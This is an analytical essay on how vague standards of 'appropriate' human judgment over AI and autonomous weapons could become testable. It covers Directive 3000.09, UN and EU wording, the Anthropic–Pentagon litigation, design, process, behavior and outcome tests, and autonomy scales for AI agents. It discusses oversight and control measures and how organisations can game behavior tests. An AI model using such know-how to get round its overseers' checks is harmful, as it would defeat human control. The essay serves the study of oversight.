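# Making "appropriate" human judgment testable in AI oversight standards

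## What standards of "appropriate" human judgment say

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can select or attack targets with some independence from their operators. Its best-known sentence requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The sentence first appeared in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and is almost unchanged in the edition that replaced it, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Neither edition defines or quantifies "appropriate levels".

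Many rules for artificial intelligence require "appropriate" human judgment without saying what that means. The legislatures, ministries and companies that write them want a person to have a real part in what a machine does, but they know that the right part differs between a missile battery and a hospital ward. The overseer, meaning the person whose judgment the standard requires, may be a driver, a clinician, an operator, a commander or a desk reviewer. Whoever certifies the system must work out how much judgment is enough and what would prove it.

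### The American sentence and its relatives

The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive ends with a glossary of seventeen terms, including "operator", "failure" and "state transition matrix", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that both editions leave unclear what an appropriate level of human judgment is and who determines it. The main change to the sentence requiring such judgment was from "shall" to "will", so that weapons "will be designed" to allow it. Human Rights Watch takes "shall" as the mark of a legal obligation and "will" as a statement about what is certain to happen. A Pentagon official told a civil society briefing that the department had not intended a change, and DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology site, quoted another official describing the whole update as "a clarification, not a major change".

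In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, though no new version had become public by early December. The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write the phrase into law. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise the weapon, intervene, and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An inspector could check each of these requirements, but they don't specify how much human judgment is needed. The news outlet NOTUS observed in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the bill "falls short of detailing what that human judgment would look like".

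Other bodies use similar phrases. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". British defense policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, calls the British, NATO and American phrases "siblings". In civilian law, Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires oversight measures for high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

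| Wording | The human's part | Purpose | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Commanders and operators judge | Human decision over the use of force | How much judgment, at what moment, and who settles that |
| UN draft: "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Judgment and control | Compliance with international law, above all the law of armed conflict | Which features of a context raise or lower the demand |
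| Britain: "appropriate human oversight" | Oversight | "Meaningful human control" | What kind of involvement suits which context |
| NATO: "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Judgment and care | Clear human responsibility | What separates one level from the next |
| EU AI Act: "commensurate" oversight | Oversight by natural persons | Preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | How much oversight a given risk calls for |

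All of these wordings make the amount of oversight depend on circumstances. The EU text is the most informative because it lists them: risk, autonomy and context. But it doesn't say how they determine the amount, so two companies selling the same product could settle on very different amounts of oversight without either contradicting the text. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes the American phrase in much the same way, with circumstances that include the weapon's function, the time available to engage, the operating environment and the ways the weapon might fail. US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague.

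Delegations can also agree on words well before they agree on meaning. In September 2025 delegations to the UN talks were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later the wording under discussion was "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because it made clear that humans exercise the control. The group's chair later told a United Nations committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Turkey stated for the United Nations record that, in its reading, the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

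### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand classifies systems by the person's role in the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can approve or stop the action.

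Just Security roughly matches a human in the loop to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and a human on the loop to operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves but let the operator intervene. The Israeli Harpy, which from the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radars on its own, arguably had the human out of the loop.

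The label "in the loop" or "on the loop" describes how people use a machine as much as the machine itself. The arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on whether to engage, which makes the same drone an in-the-loop system.

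Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, though officials have repeatedly thought it does. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. The think tank CSIS called him "simply wrong" in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase does not appear in the directive, which defines weapons that engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" and specifies who must approve them.

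Even a correct label conveys little about judgment. Suppose a bank's software proposes freezing accounts that appear to be hijacked, and a clerk must approve each freeze before it takes effect. In one version of the job, she has ten minutes to decide. She can see the customer's history and the payments that raised the alarm, phone the customer, refuse the freeze, or ask for more time. In the other version, she has ten seconds and sees only a name and an "approve" button. If she does nothing, the proposal lapses.

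Both versions put a human in the loop at the same formal level, and both log that a person approved the freeze. The clerk's judgment differs, though, because in ten minutes she can form her own view of whether a thief has taken over the account, while in ten seconds she can only decide whether to trust the software, with nothing on the screen to base that decision on.

Military planners already have to think about very short human reviews. The Cove describes a commander with ninety seconds to authorize a strike that an ally's AI model recommends with a confidence of 0.94. Analysts the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building the intelligence behind it, and the legal officer has thirty of the ninety seconds to give advice. The same article recounts reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza approved recommendations from a system called Lavender after about twenty seconds' thought,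 which would mean that a human was in the loop every time. The specifics remain in dispute, and the Israel Defense Forces called the published figures "baseless in fact" and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

### Judgment, control and oversight

The standards also use different nouns for the human's part, which are worth distinguishing because people often treat them as synonyms. A person exercises judgment when she weighs a case and reaches a conclusion that could have gone the other way. Control is power over the outcome, such as the power to start, limit or stop the machine. Oversight is a continuing responsibility for how the system performs across many cases, with authority to correct or withdraw it.

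A person can have control, judgment or oversight without the other two. The clerk who spends ten seconds on each file has control, since no account freezes without her approval, but she exercises hardly any judgment. A colleague who studies each file for ten minutes but cannot block a freeze exercises judgment but has no control. Their manager, who reads the monthly error figures and can switch the software off, oversees the system without deciding any single case.

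The difference between judgment and control affects what a test can detect. The GGE on LAWS draft lists measures by which states should ensure "judgement and control", and most of them concern control: limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and number of engagements, a ban on the system changing its own mission parameters, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Engineers could check much of that from the design. Judgment comes in mainly through one item, which calls for a human to assess legal obligations. A weapon could meet every control measure on the list even if its overseer approved each attack without reading what they were approving.

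### From an open-ended standard to a test

A rule specifies in advance what is required, such as "two people must confirm the match" or a speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour. An open-ended standard names a quality and lets whoever applies it decide how much is required, as when the law requires motorists to drive at a reasonable speed. Directive 3000.09 contains both. Under one of its rules, three named senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate levels of human judgment, which is an open-ended standard.

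Rules can be unclear in some cases too. The Department of Defense lets semi-autonomous weapons engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Its definition includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but excludes a general class, such as a model of tank. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched at such a formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. Still, two lawyers could apply the definition to most cases and agree, which can't be expected with "appropriate".

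Operationalizing a requirement means replacing an abstract demand with things that people can observe and a threshold that decides pass or fail. This takes a concept, an indicator, a threshold and evidence. For the bank, the concept might be that the clerk forms her own view of each proposed freeze. An indicator is a quantity that should rise and fall with the concept. The share of mistaken proposals that the clerk refuses is a better indicator than the minutes she spends on each file. Minutes are easy to log, but she can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. The test also needs to measure the share of sound proposals that she approves, because otherwise a clerk who refused everything would get full marks.

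The threshold might then be that the clerk refuses nine in ten of the mistaken proposals and passes nine in ten of the sound ones. To test the first part, the bank could slip fifty proposals known to be mistaken into a month of ordinary work. If the clerk with ten minutes refuses 46 of them, she meets that threshold, while the clerk with ten seconds misses it if she refuses only 15. These figures are invented, and someone at the bank would have to choose the threshold. Once it is chosen, though, the test results show a difference between the two versions of the job that the log does not.

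The Pentagon's 2023 directive repeats a set of AI principles, including one that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It also directs the department's research and engineering chief to work with its chief AI officer on "concrete, testable requirements" for putting those principles into practice, but it contains no such requirement for judgment.

An article in The Cove proposes a separate procedural standard for each combination of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for the AI, forty-five in all. It leaves the military to write the standards but offers sample procedures. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item by name before authorizing the strike. A recording would show whether they had followed the procedure, but not whether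 the commander was still thinking clearly with the machine's recommendation on the screen. The article warns that an institution that checks only the procedure will misjudge the commander's thinking.

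## Whether the level should be left open

The most detailed official defense of leaving "appropriate" vague is the United States' working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). The paper calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" and denies that one level of human judgment could suit every context. It argues, roughly, that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the task and the setting, and that nobody who drafts a standard can foresee all the settings, so any level fixed in advance would be too strict in some of them and too lax in others.

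### The case for a flexible word

The best evidence that the appropriate level of human judgment varies comes from defensive weapons. The US paper cites the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot systems, which help shoot down incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. With a missile seconds away, a sailor who had to approve every shot might approve it too late. The paper also cites an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and gives control back once the danger has passed. The aircraft still does what the pilot would have wanted.

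The same paper gives its own example of control without judgment: an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike. It adds that automation can increase judgment by taking over basic tasks and giving the operator time to understand the wider situation. The easiest rule to write is that a person must approve every strike, but an operator who presses the button by reflex would comply with it.

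The United States argued that technology changes too quickly for fixed standards. A weapon that would risk indiscriminate effects if built today might, with later technology, spare more civilians than the alternatives. The United States therefore opposed codifying best practices or setting new international standards, because these might soon become obsolete. It proposed that states share their practices and review their own weapons, guided by general principles of the law of war such as distinction (telling combatants from civilians) and proportionality.

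If both premises hold, a fixed level will require too much human judgment in some cases and too little in others. Suppose a treaty required two people to spend a minute each on every engagement. Ships could no longer use the Phalanx against a fast missile. A staff taking several days to plan an attack on a building could easily meet the requirement, but a minute each would be far too little.

*Rules Versus Standards*, by the law professor Louis Kaplow (1992), gives a more general account of when open wording is worthwhile. In his analysis, standards differ from rules in timing, because a court or other adjudicator decides what a standard requires only after people have acted. Rules usually take more effort to write, but standards usually take more effort to use because both the people who must comply and those who judge them have to work out what the standard requires.

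Whether a rule is cheaper than an open-ended standard therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a regulator could spend $2 million finding out how much human review a bank should give to frozen accounts, and then write a rule. Under a standard, each bank would instead spend $50,000 on its own study. The standard would be cheaper with ten banks, which would spend $500,000 in total, but the rule would be far cheaper with a thousand, which would spend $50 million. The two would cost the same at forty banks. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of reading and enforcing the rule.

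Kaplow's account supports the Pentagon's wording more than the EU's. New kinds of autonomous weapon come up for approval rarely, and each may differ a lot from the last. The EU AI Act governs many companies selling similar products, so many of them will have to answer nearly the same question. Even for weapons, the argument favors openness only until a military approves a particular weapon. Crews may then use that weapon thousands of times, and it makes little sense for each crew to work out again how much judgment it needs.

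People are also more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. A standard whose meaning is settled only after people act gives them less guidance beforehand, which is a serious drawback for decisions such as airstrikes.

### Where the premises give way

Few people dispute that the right amount of judgment varies. Human Rights Watch, which has criticized the American phrase for years, told the UN talks that it could accept the term "context-appropriate human judgment and control" but cared more about how states characterized the idea. It wanted states to explicitly ban weapons that inherently lack such control and to restore a deleted passage requiring a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. Under that proposal, the level could still vary above a minimum.

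The claim that a fixed level must be too strict or too lax is weaker, because it assumes that a level fixed in advance must be the same for everyone. Kaplow separated how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of conduct from whether it draws those distinctions before or after people act, and did so again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule set in advance can have as many branches as its drafters choose to write.

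Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) proposed this for weapons. The "if" part of each rule describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks. The "then" part states which of five types of shared control the law requires for that use, ranging from the most human control to the most machine control. Such rules might let a ship's gun fire at incoming missiles under supervision, but require a person to choose each target when a weapon attacks vehicles in a town.

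A defender of open wording can fairly reply that someone still has to think of the branches, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about foresight. Drafters could apply the strictest level to any situation the rule does not mention until someone reviews it, though a useful new defense might sit idle during the review. They could also revise the rule. Pentagon policy already requires the department to update or cancel each of its directives within ten years, as Human Rights Watch notes. A treaty among dozens of states is much harder to amend, so the American argument from obsolescence is stronger against a treaty than against a detailed rule in the Pentagon's own directive.

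The Patriot missile defense system shows why experience matters as well as foresight. The US paper cites it as a weapon for which less human involvement may be better. The paper later mentions studies of accidents in which Patriots shot down friendly aircraft, and concludes that better training and procedures could prevent such mistakes. The army could not work out everything its operators needed to do just from knowing that the weapon must react quickly.

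In law, a requirement can be breached even if its content was not defined in advance, so Human Rights Watch's complaint that the level is undefined does not by itself show that nobody could breach it. Courts regularly find that motorists drove unreasonably, although no statute lists every unreasonable way to drive. They can do so because a judge who was not involved decides what counts as unreasonable, and because each published decision makes the next case a little easier to predict.

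The Pentagon's standard has no equivalent of that judge. The three officials who verify that a weapon allows appropriate levels of judgment belong to the department that is seeking the weapon, and their decisions do not form a body of public precedent. Human Rights Watch points out that the department can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a department spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. When a participant in a 2023 briefing asked whether any weapon had been through it, an official declined to discuss individual systems.

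One reply is that the review brings military, acquisition, legal and policy experts together, and outsiders might lack both the expertise and the security clearances. The United States also argues that commanders and operators remain responsible for their decisions to use force, whatever weapon they use. A commander who orders an unlawful attack can therefore be punished even if nobody finds a breach of the directive. But this responsibility protects against unlawful attacks better than it protects against operators exercising too little judgment. An operator who approves every recommendation unread may go months without an unlawful strike, and the law of war would give nobody an occasion to examine how the operator had been working.

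Article 36 (2013), a British disarmament group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, took a position between the two camps. It wanted a new international instrument to be broad and flexible, but also to guide national reviewers on how to assess whether a weapon allows the necessary human control. The general text could then leave the level open, and reviewers would set it for each weapon before its use. This answers most of the argument from variation, but it does not make the reviewers independent.

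### Fixed limits and "any lawful use"

In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, over fixed versus open wording led to a lawsuit. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate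 Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Anthropic's limits were rules, since they excluded two kinds of use in all circumstances. "Lawful" is a much more open standard. Its content comes from many statutes, treaties and court decisions, and the government's own lawyers are the first to apply it. It also does not guarantee any particular level of human judgment, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after senior review and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. Anthropic was therefore asking for something stricter than existing policy, while the government wanted a contract whose limits would change with the law.

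Anthropic's argument was partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. In 2018 the US delegation had warned that technology would outrun fixed standards. Anthropic used a similar concern to support limits, warning that technology had already outrun the law on which an open contract would depend.

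The government's case was about who makes the decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. This is a real difficulty with fixed limits, because unforeseen cases will come up, somebody has to decide on exceptions, and a military has good reason not to want that person to work for a supplier. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another vendor if it could not accept the terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

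The court record also shows that a clear limit can be untestable. Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's prompts, or directly observe how the department used the model. Lawyers might have agreed on most of what the restrictions prohibited, but Anthropic could not check for itself whether the Pentagon had complied.

The courts have so far split. On 27 August the California court set aside a designation the Pentagon had made under one procurement law. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a broader 2018 law. Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*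 (2026) that the majority took seriously the risk that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company still shapes each new version of Claude through training, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length. The majority also held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, and that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

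Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Neither ruling decides how much human judgment an autonomous weapon needs, because the judges were interpreting procurement law and the Constitution.

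### Four kinds of test

Whether the wording is fixed or open, someone has to be able to check compliance. The evidence can concern the system's design, how an organization approved it, how its overseers behave, or the outcomes of its use.

A design test checks whether an overseer has the means to intervene. For example, Directive 3000.09 requires that trained operators can readily understand the weapon's interface, get traceable feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Most of the features that the Senate's defense bill would require, as the Arms Control Association lists them, are of this kind. Engineers can check most such features before anyone uses the system. But the bank clerk can block any freeze by doing nothing, so her job would pass a design test that checked only for that power, even though she has just ten seconds for each file.

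A process test checks whether a named person or body examined the system and approved it. It shows who took responsibility and leaves a record for investigators. It also lets reviewers consider features that the drafters did not imagine. But approval does not prove that the review was careful. A committee can approve a file it has barely read, and an instructor can certify operators who learned little from their course. An organization can also define its systems so that few of them ever need review. In 2019, the Pentagon said that no weapon had required senior review. This could mean that the military had built nothing new enough to need it, or that it had read the requirement narrowly.

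A behavior test measures whether overseers at work notice the machine's errors and stop them. Only this kind of test would reliably catch the operator in the US paper who presses the button by reflex. He fails if he approves strikes that he should have refused, even though his interface may be excellent and his training certificate genuine. An organization can game such a test by announcing it in advance, planting errors that anyone would spot, or choosing its most rested staff. One can infer little about total harm even from an honest result without knowing how often the machine goes wrong. An overseer who catches 90 percent of 1,000 errors lets 100 through, while one who catches half of 20 errors lets 10 through.

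An outcome test measures the harm itself. It sets either a limit or a comparator that the system and its overseer together must match or beat. The US paper uses a comparator when it says that automated defenses hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could by hand. For someone who cares only about safety, this may be the most important of the four tests. But it cannot show that the human contributed anything. A very accurate machine could pass with its overseer asleep, which matters if the standard is meant to ensure that a person makes decisions about killing.

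Outcome tests also depend on what counts as harm. The Pentagon's 2012 directive defined an "unintended engagement" as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 edition refers to force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch worries that a strike on an intended target that also harms civilians nearby might no longer count as a failure. A Pentagon official replied that the department had wanted to broaden the definition. If Human Rights Watch is right, a weapon could have a better record under the new definition even if it hurt just as many people.

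The literature on regulation offers some guidance on which test to choose. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes between prescribing a technology, setting a level of performance, and requiring organizations to plan and manage their own risks. These approaches correspond fairly closely to design, outcome and process tests. A behavior test is a kind of performance test applied to the overseer instead of the final harm.

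Prescribing a technology works best when the regulated organizations are similar enough for one solution to suit most of them. Setting a performance level works best when regulators can measure the results. Coglianese and Lazer argued that requiring good management makes most sense when the organizations differ and the results are hard to measure. Autonomous weapons fit that description, because they differ widely and outsiders can seldom establish what happened in a strike. This is a stronger reason for the American preference for internal review than the flexibility of the word "appropriate". But Coglianese and Lazer also recognized that what counts as good management can be unclear, so a regulator who replaces "appropriate judgment" with "adequate review" still has a vague word to define. The bank, however, can test its clerks' performance directly, because it makes many similar decisions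 and can usually find out later whether a thief had taken over the account.

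## What scales of autonomy measure and what they leave out

A scale of autonomy ranks systems by how much of a task the machine does instead of a person. Engineers and researchers have written such scales for undersea vehicles, cars, surgical robots and AI agents. A regulator could make "appropriate" human judgment testable simply by naming the highest level it will accept for each use, but only if the levels measure what the regulator cares about.

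### From one scale to four

The best-known scale came out of research on undersea vehicles that people steer from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators could share jobs such as searching for objects and recovering them with a computer. They listed ten ways to divide the work. In the shortened form that later authors usually reproduce, the steps are roughly these:

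1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the human only if the human asks.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
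10. It decides and acts without regard to the human.

Step 5 is roughly what people mean by a human in the loop, and step 6 is one version of a human on the loop. The scale mainly concerns who chooses the action and leaves out where the information behind the choice came from.

In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens published a more detailed model. It gives a system a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

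One bank's version of the software that proposes freezing accounts might collect every payment, login and change of address by itself, which would put it near the top of the scale for gathering information. It would also rate high for analysis, because it turns these records into a risk score that nobody at the bank recalculates. It would rate in the middle for deciding, since it recommends a freeze and the clerk accepts or refuses. It would rate at the bottom for acting, because the clerk has to open another program and freeze the account herself.

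A second bank could do the reverse. An employee phones customers, works out whether a thief has probably taken over an account, and fills in a form. If the employee ticks certain boxes, the software freezes the account at once, without anyone's approval. This software is low on the first two functions and high on the last two.

It is hard to say which bank's software is more autonomous overall, but how they divide the work matters for human judgment. The clerk at the first bank makes every decision, but the software selects everything she knows about the case. If it omits the customer's holiday abroad, she will probably miss it too. At the second bank, a person establishes the facts and the software applies a fixed rule to them.

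*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a similar division of a pilot's work. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots made more tracking errors when they did everything manually than under partial or full automation, and they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The researchers concluded that performance alone was a reason to leave weapon release to the pilot.

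### Scales for AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks them by the user's role. It illustrates all five levels with the same model, the same tools and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What happens in the example | What the user can do |
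|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports | Direct the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, and the two divide the work | Edit the plan and take over the agent's tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks which literature to explore further | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approve or refuse |
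| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the full report alone | Read the logs and switch the agent off |

Only the user's role changes in the example, which shows that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which has its own six-level scale for automated research, also separates the two. It calls on researchers to report autonomy separately from reliability, risk and several other properties.

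Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, they would add human approval, then human advice, and so on until it reached that rate.

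This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to finish its work, which can differ a lot from how much oversight the work needs. If the required success rate were 95 percent, an agent that paid 95 percent of invoices correctly without help would reach the top level, even if it paid the wrong people for the other 5 percent. The procedure also does not clearly separate autonomy from capability, because a weaker model in an otherwise identical agent might need more help and get a lower level.

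Several scales from 2026 grade kinds of action instead of whole products. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adapts the four-function model to software security and sets a maximum level for each class of action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades what an organization allows an agent to do, regardless of what the agent is able to do. At the third of its five levels, a person must approve each action unless the agent can reverse it or has safeguards that limit the damage.

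Any such scheme should list reversibility separately. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorizes it. For example, a payment is no easier to recover when a human has approved it.

### What the number leaves out

The steps on these scales are ordered but not evenly spaced. Moving from step 8 to step 9 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale changes only the conditions under which the computer reports what it did. Moving from step 5 to step 6 changes what happens if the human does nothing. The customer's account stays open at step 5 but freezes at step 6. Averaging a system's levels across the four functions therefore makes little sense, as does calling a system at step 8 twice as autonomous as one at step 4.

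Even the order of the levels is open to dispute. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that levels "aren't consistently ordinal", because people use "autonomy" to mean both self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Other machines have more freedom than they can handle, and it isn't obvious where either kind belongs on a single scale.

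A level also describes who does what, but not how well they do it. A clerk works at level 5 whether they have ten minutes for each file or ten seconds.

Finally, systems at the same level of autonomy can carry very different risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing the level for each class of task by balancing expected harm against the cost of review. In a simple version of that calculation, a machine errs with probability *p*, each error costs *L*, an overseer catches a share *d* of the errors, and each review costs *c*. Review is worthwhile when *d* × *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

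Suppose an agent makes an error in one of every 500 actions and a review costs $2. If each error costs $5,000, the average loss without review is $10 per action, so an overseer who catches more than a fifth of the errors is worth paying for. If each error costs $200, the average loss is 40 cents, and even a perfect overseer costs more than the errors do. The agent's autonomy level could be the same in both cases, because it doesn't measure the error rate, the cost of an error, the cost of review, or the share of errors the overseer catches. A legislature might still require a human for reasons unrelated to cost, especially where the machine could kill someone.

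Different levels of autonomy can also carry nearly the same risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money entirely by itself with one that needs a single simple approval. A company's safety framework might rate the second as safer because it fails without help, but a user could remove that obstacle with one click.

### Critics and defenders

The most prominent criticism of autonomy levels came from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many military studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful" for designing systems. The board objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. It also objected that they imply a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when it may navigate by itself while a person controls its sensors.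 The board wanted the Pentagon to abandon levels and instead record which mental tasks belong to the human and which to the computer, for each phase of the mission and each rank in the chain of command.

According to the same report, a combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft often needed 170 people to support it. The board attributed this partly to commanders demanding more than the system's designers had planned for. An autonomy level assigned to the aircraft would give no information about those people.

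Bradshaw and colleagues endorsed the board's conclusion and added that levels encourage designers to treat a machine as a simple substitute for a person. In practice, automating part of a job changes the rest of it. A household robot may do the chores, but its owner now has to set its goals, watch its progress and notice when it goes wrong.

Both of these critiques rest mostly on expert judgment and examples. Jamieson and Skraaning bring more direct evidence to a debate about whether levels predict performance. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people controlling complex industrial processes, they report that human factors models showed "little utility in predicting performance outcomes". A regulator should therefore hesitate to use a level to predict how well a person will perform, at least in that kind of work.

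Defenders of autonomy scales value them mainly as a common language. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues, cites the levels of driving automation as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. A hospital could tell every supplier that no agent may operate above the approver level when changing a patient's record, and the suppliers would at least know what kind of product to offer.

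The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that Sheridan meant his levels to describe how a human and a machine are interacting at a given moment. It blamed later planners for turning them into a roadmap in which each new machine should reach a higher level than the last. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

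But a common language requires people to use the same scale, and they often don't. An article in War on the Rocks observed that different authors' levels rarely agree. The problem has persisted with AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale in which the AI is a consultant to the human at level 2, while in the scale of Feng and colleagues the human is a consultant to the AI at level 3. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* places a human who approves each action at level 2, while Feng's scale places the approver at level 4, where the human sees only some of the actions. A contract that requires "level 2" without naming the scale therefore leaves the human's role unclear.

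### A missile, a landmine and an approver who never refuses

The scale does not specify when in an operation the rating should begin. For example, an operator might study an enemy radar station for days, consult a lawyer, and launch a missile that steers itself to the station and cannot be recalled. Someone who rates only the flight would put the missile near step 10, while someone who rates the whole attack would put it at step 5 or lower, because a human made the decision and the missile carried it out.

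Whether the operator's judgment was enough depends on how long the facts behind it stay true. Little is likely to change during a thirty-second flight, but during a two-hour flight a bus full of civilians could park beside the station. The relevant quantity is the intervention window, the time between when an overseer could notice an error and when it can no longer be stopped. The operator had days before launch to notice a mistake about the station, but there is no window for an error that arises after launch.

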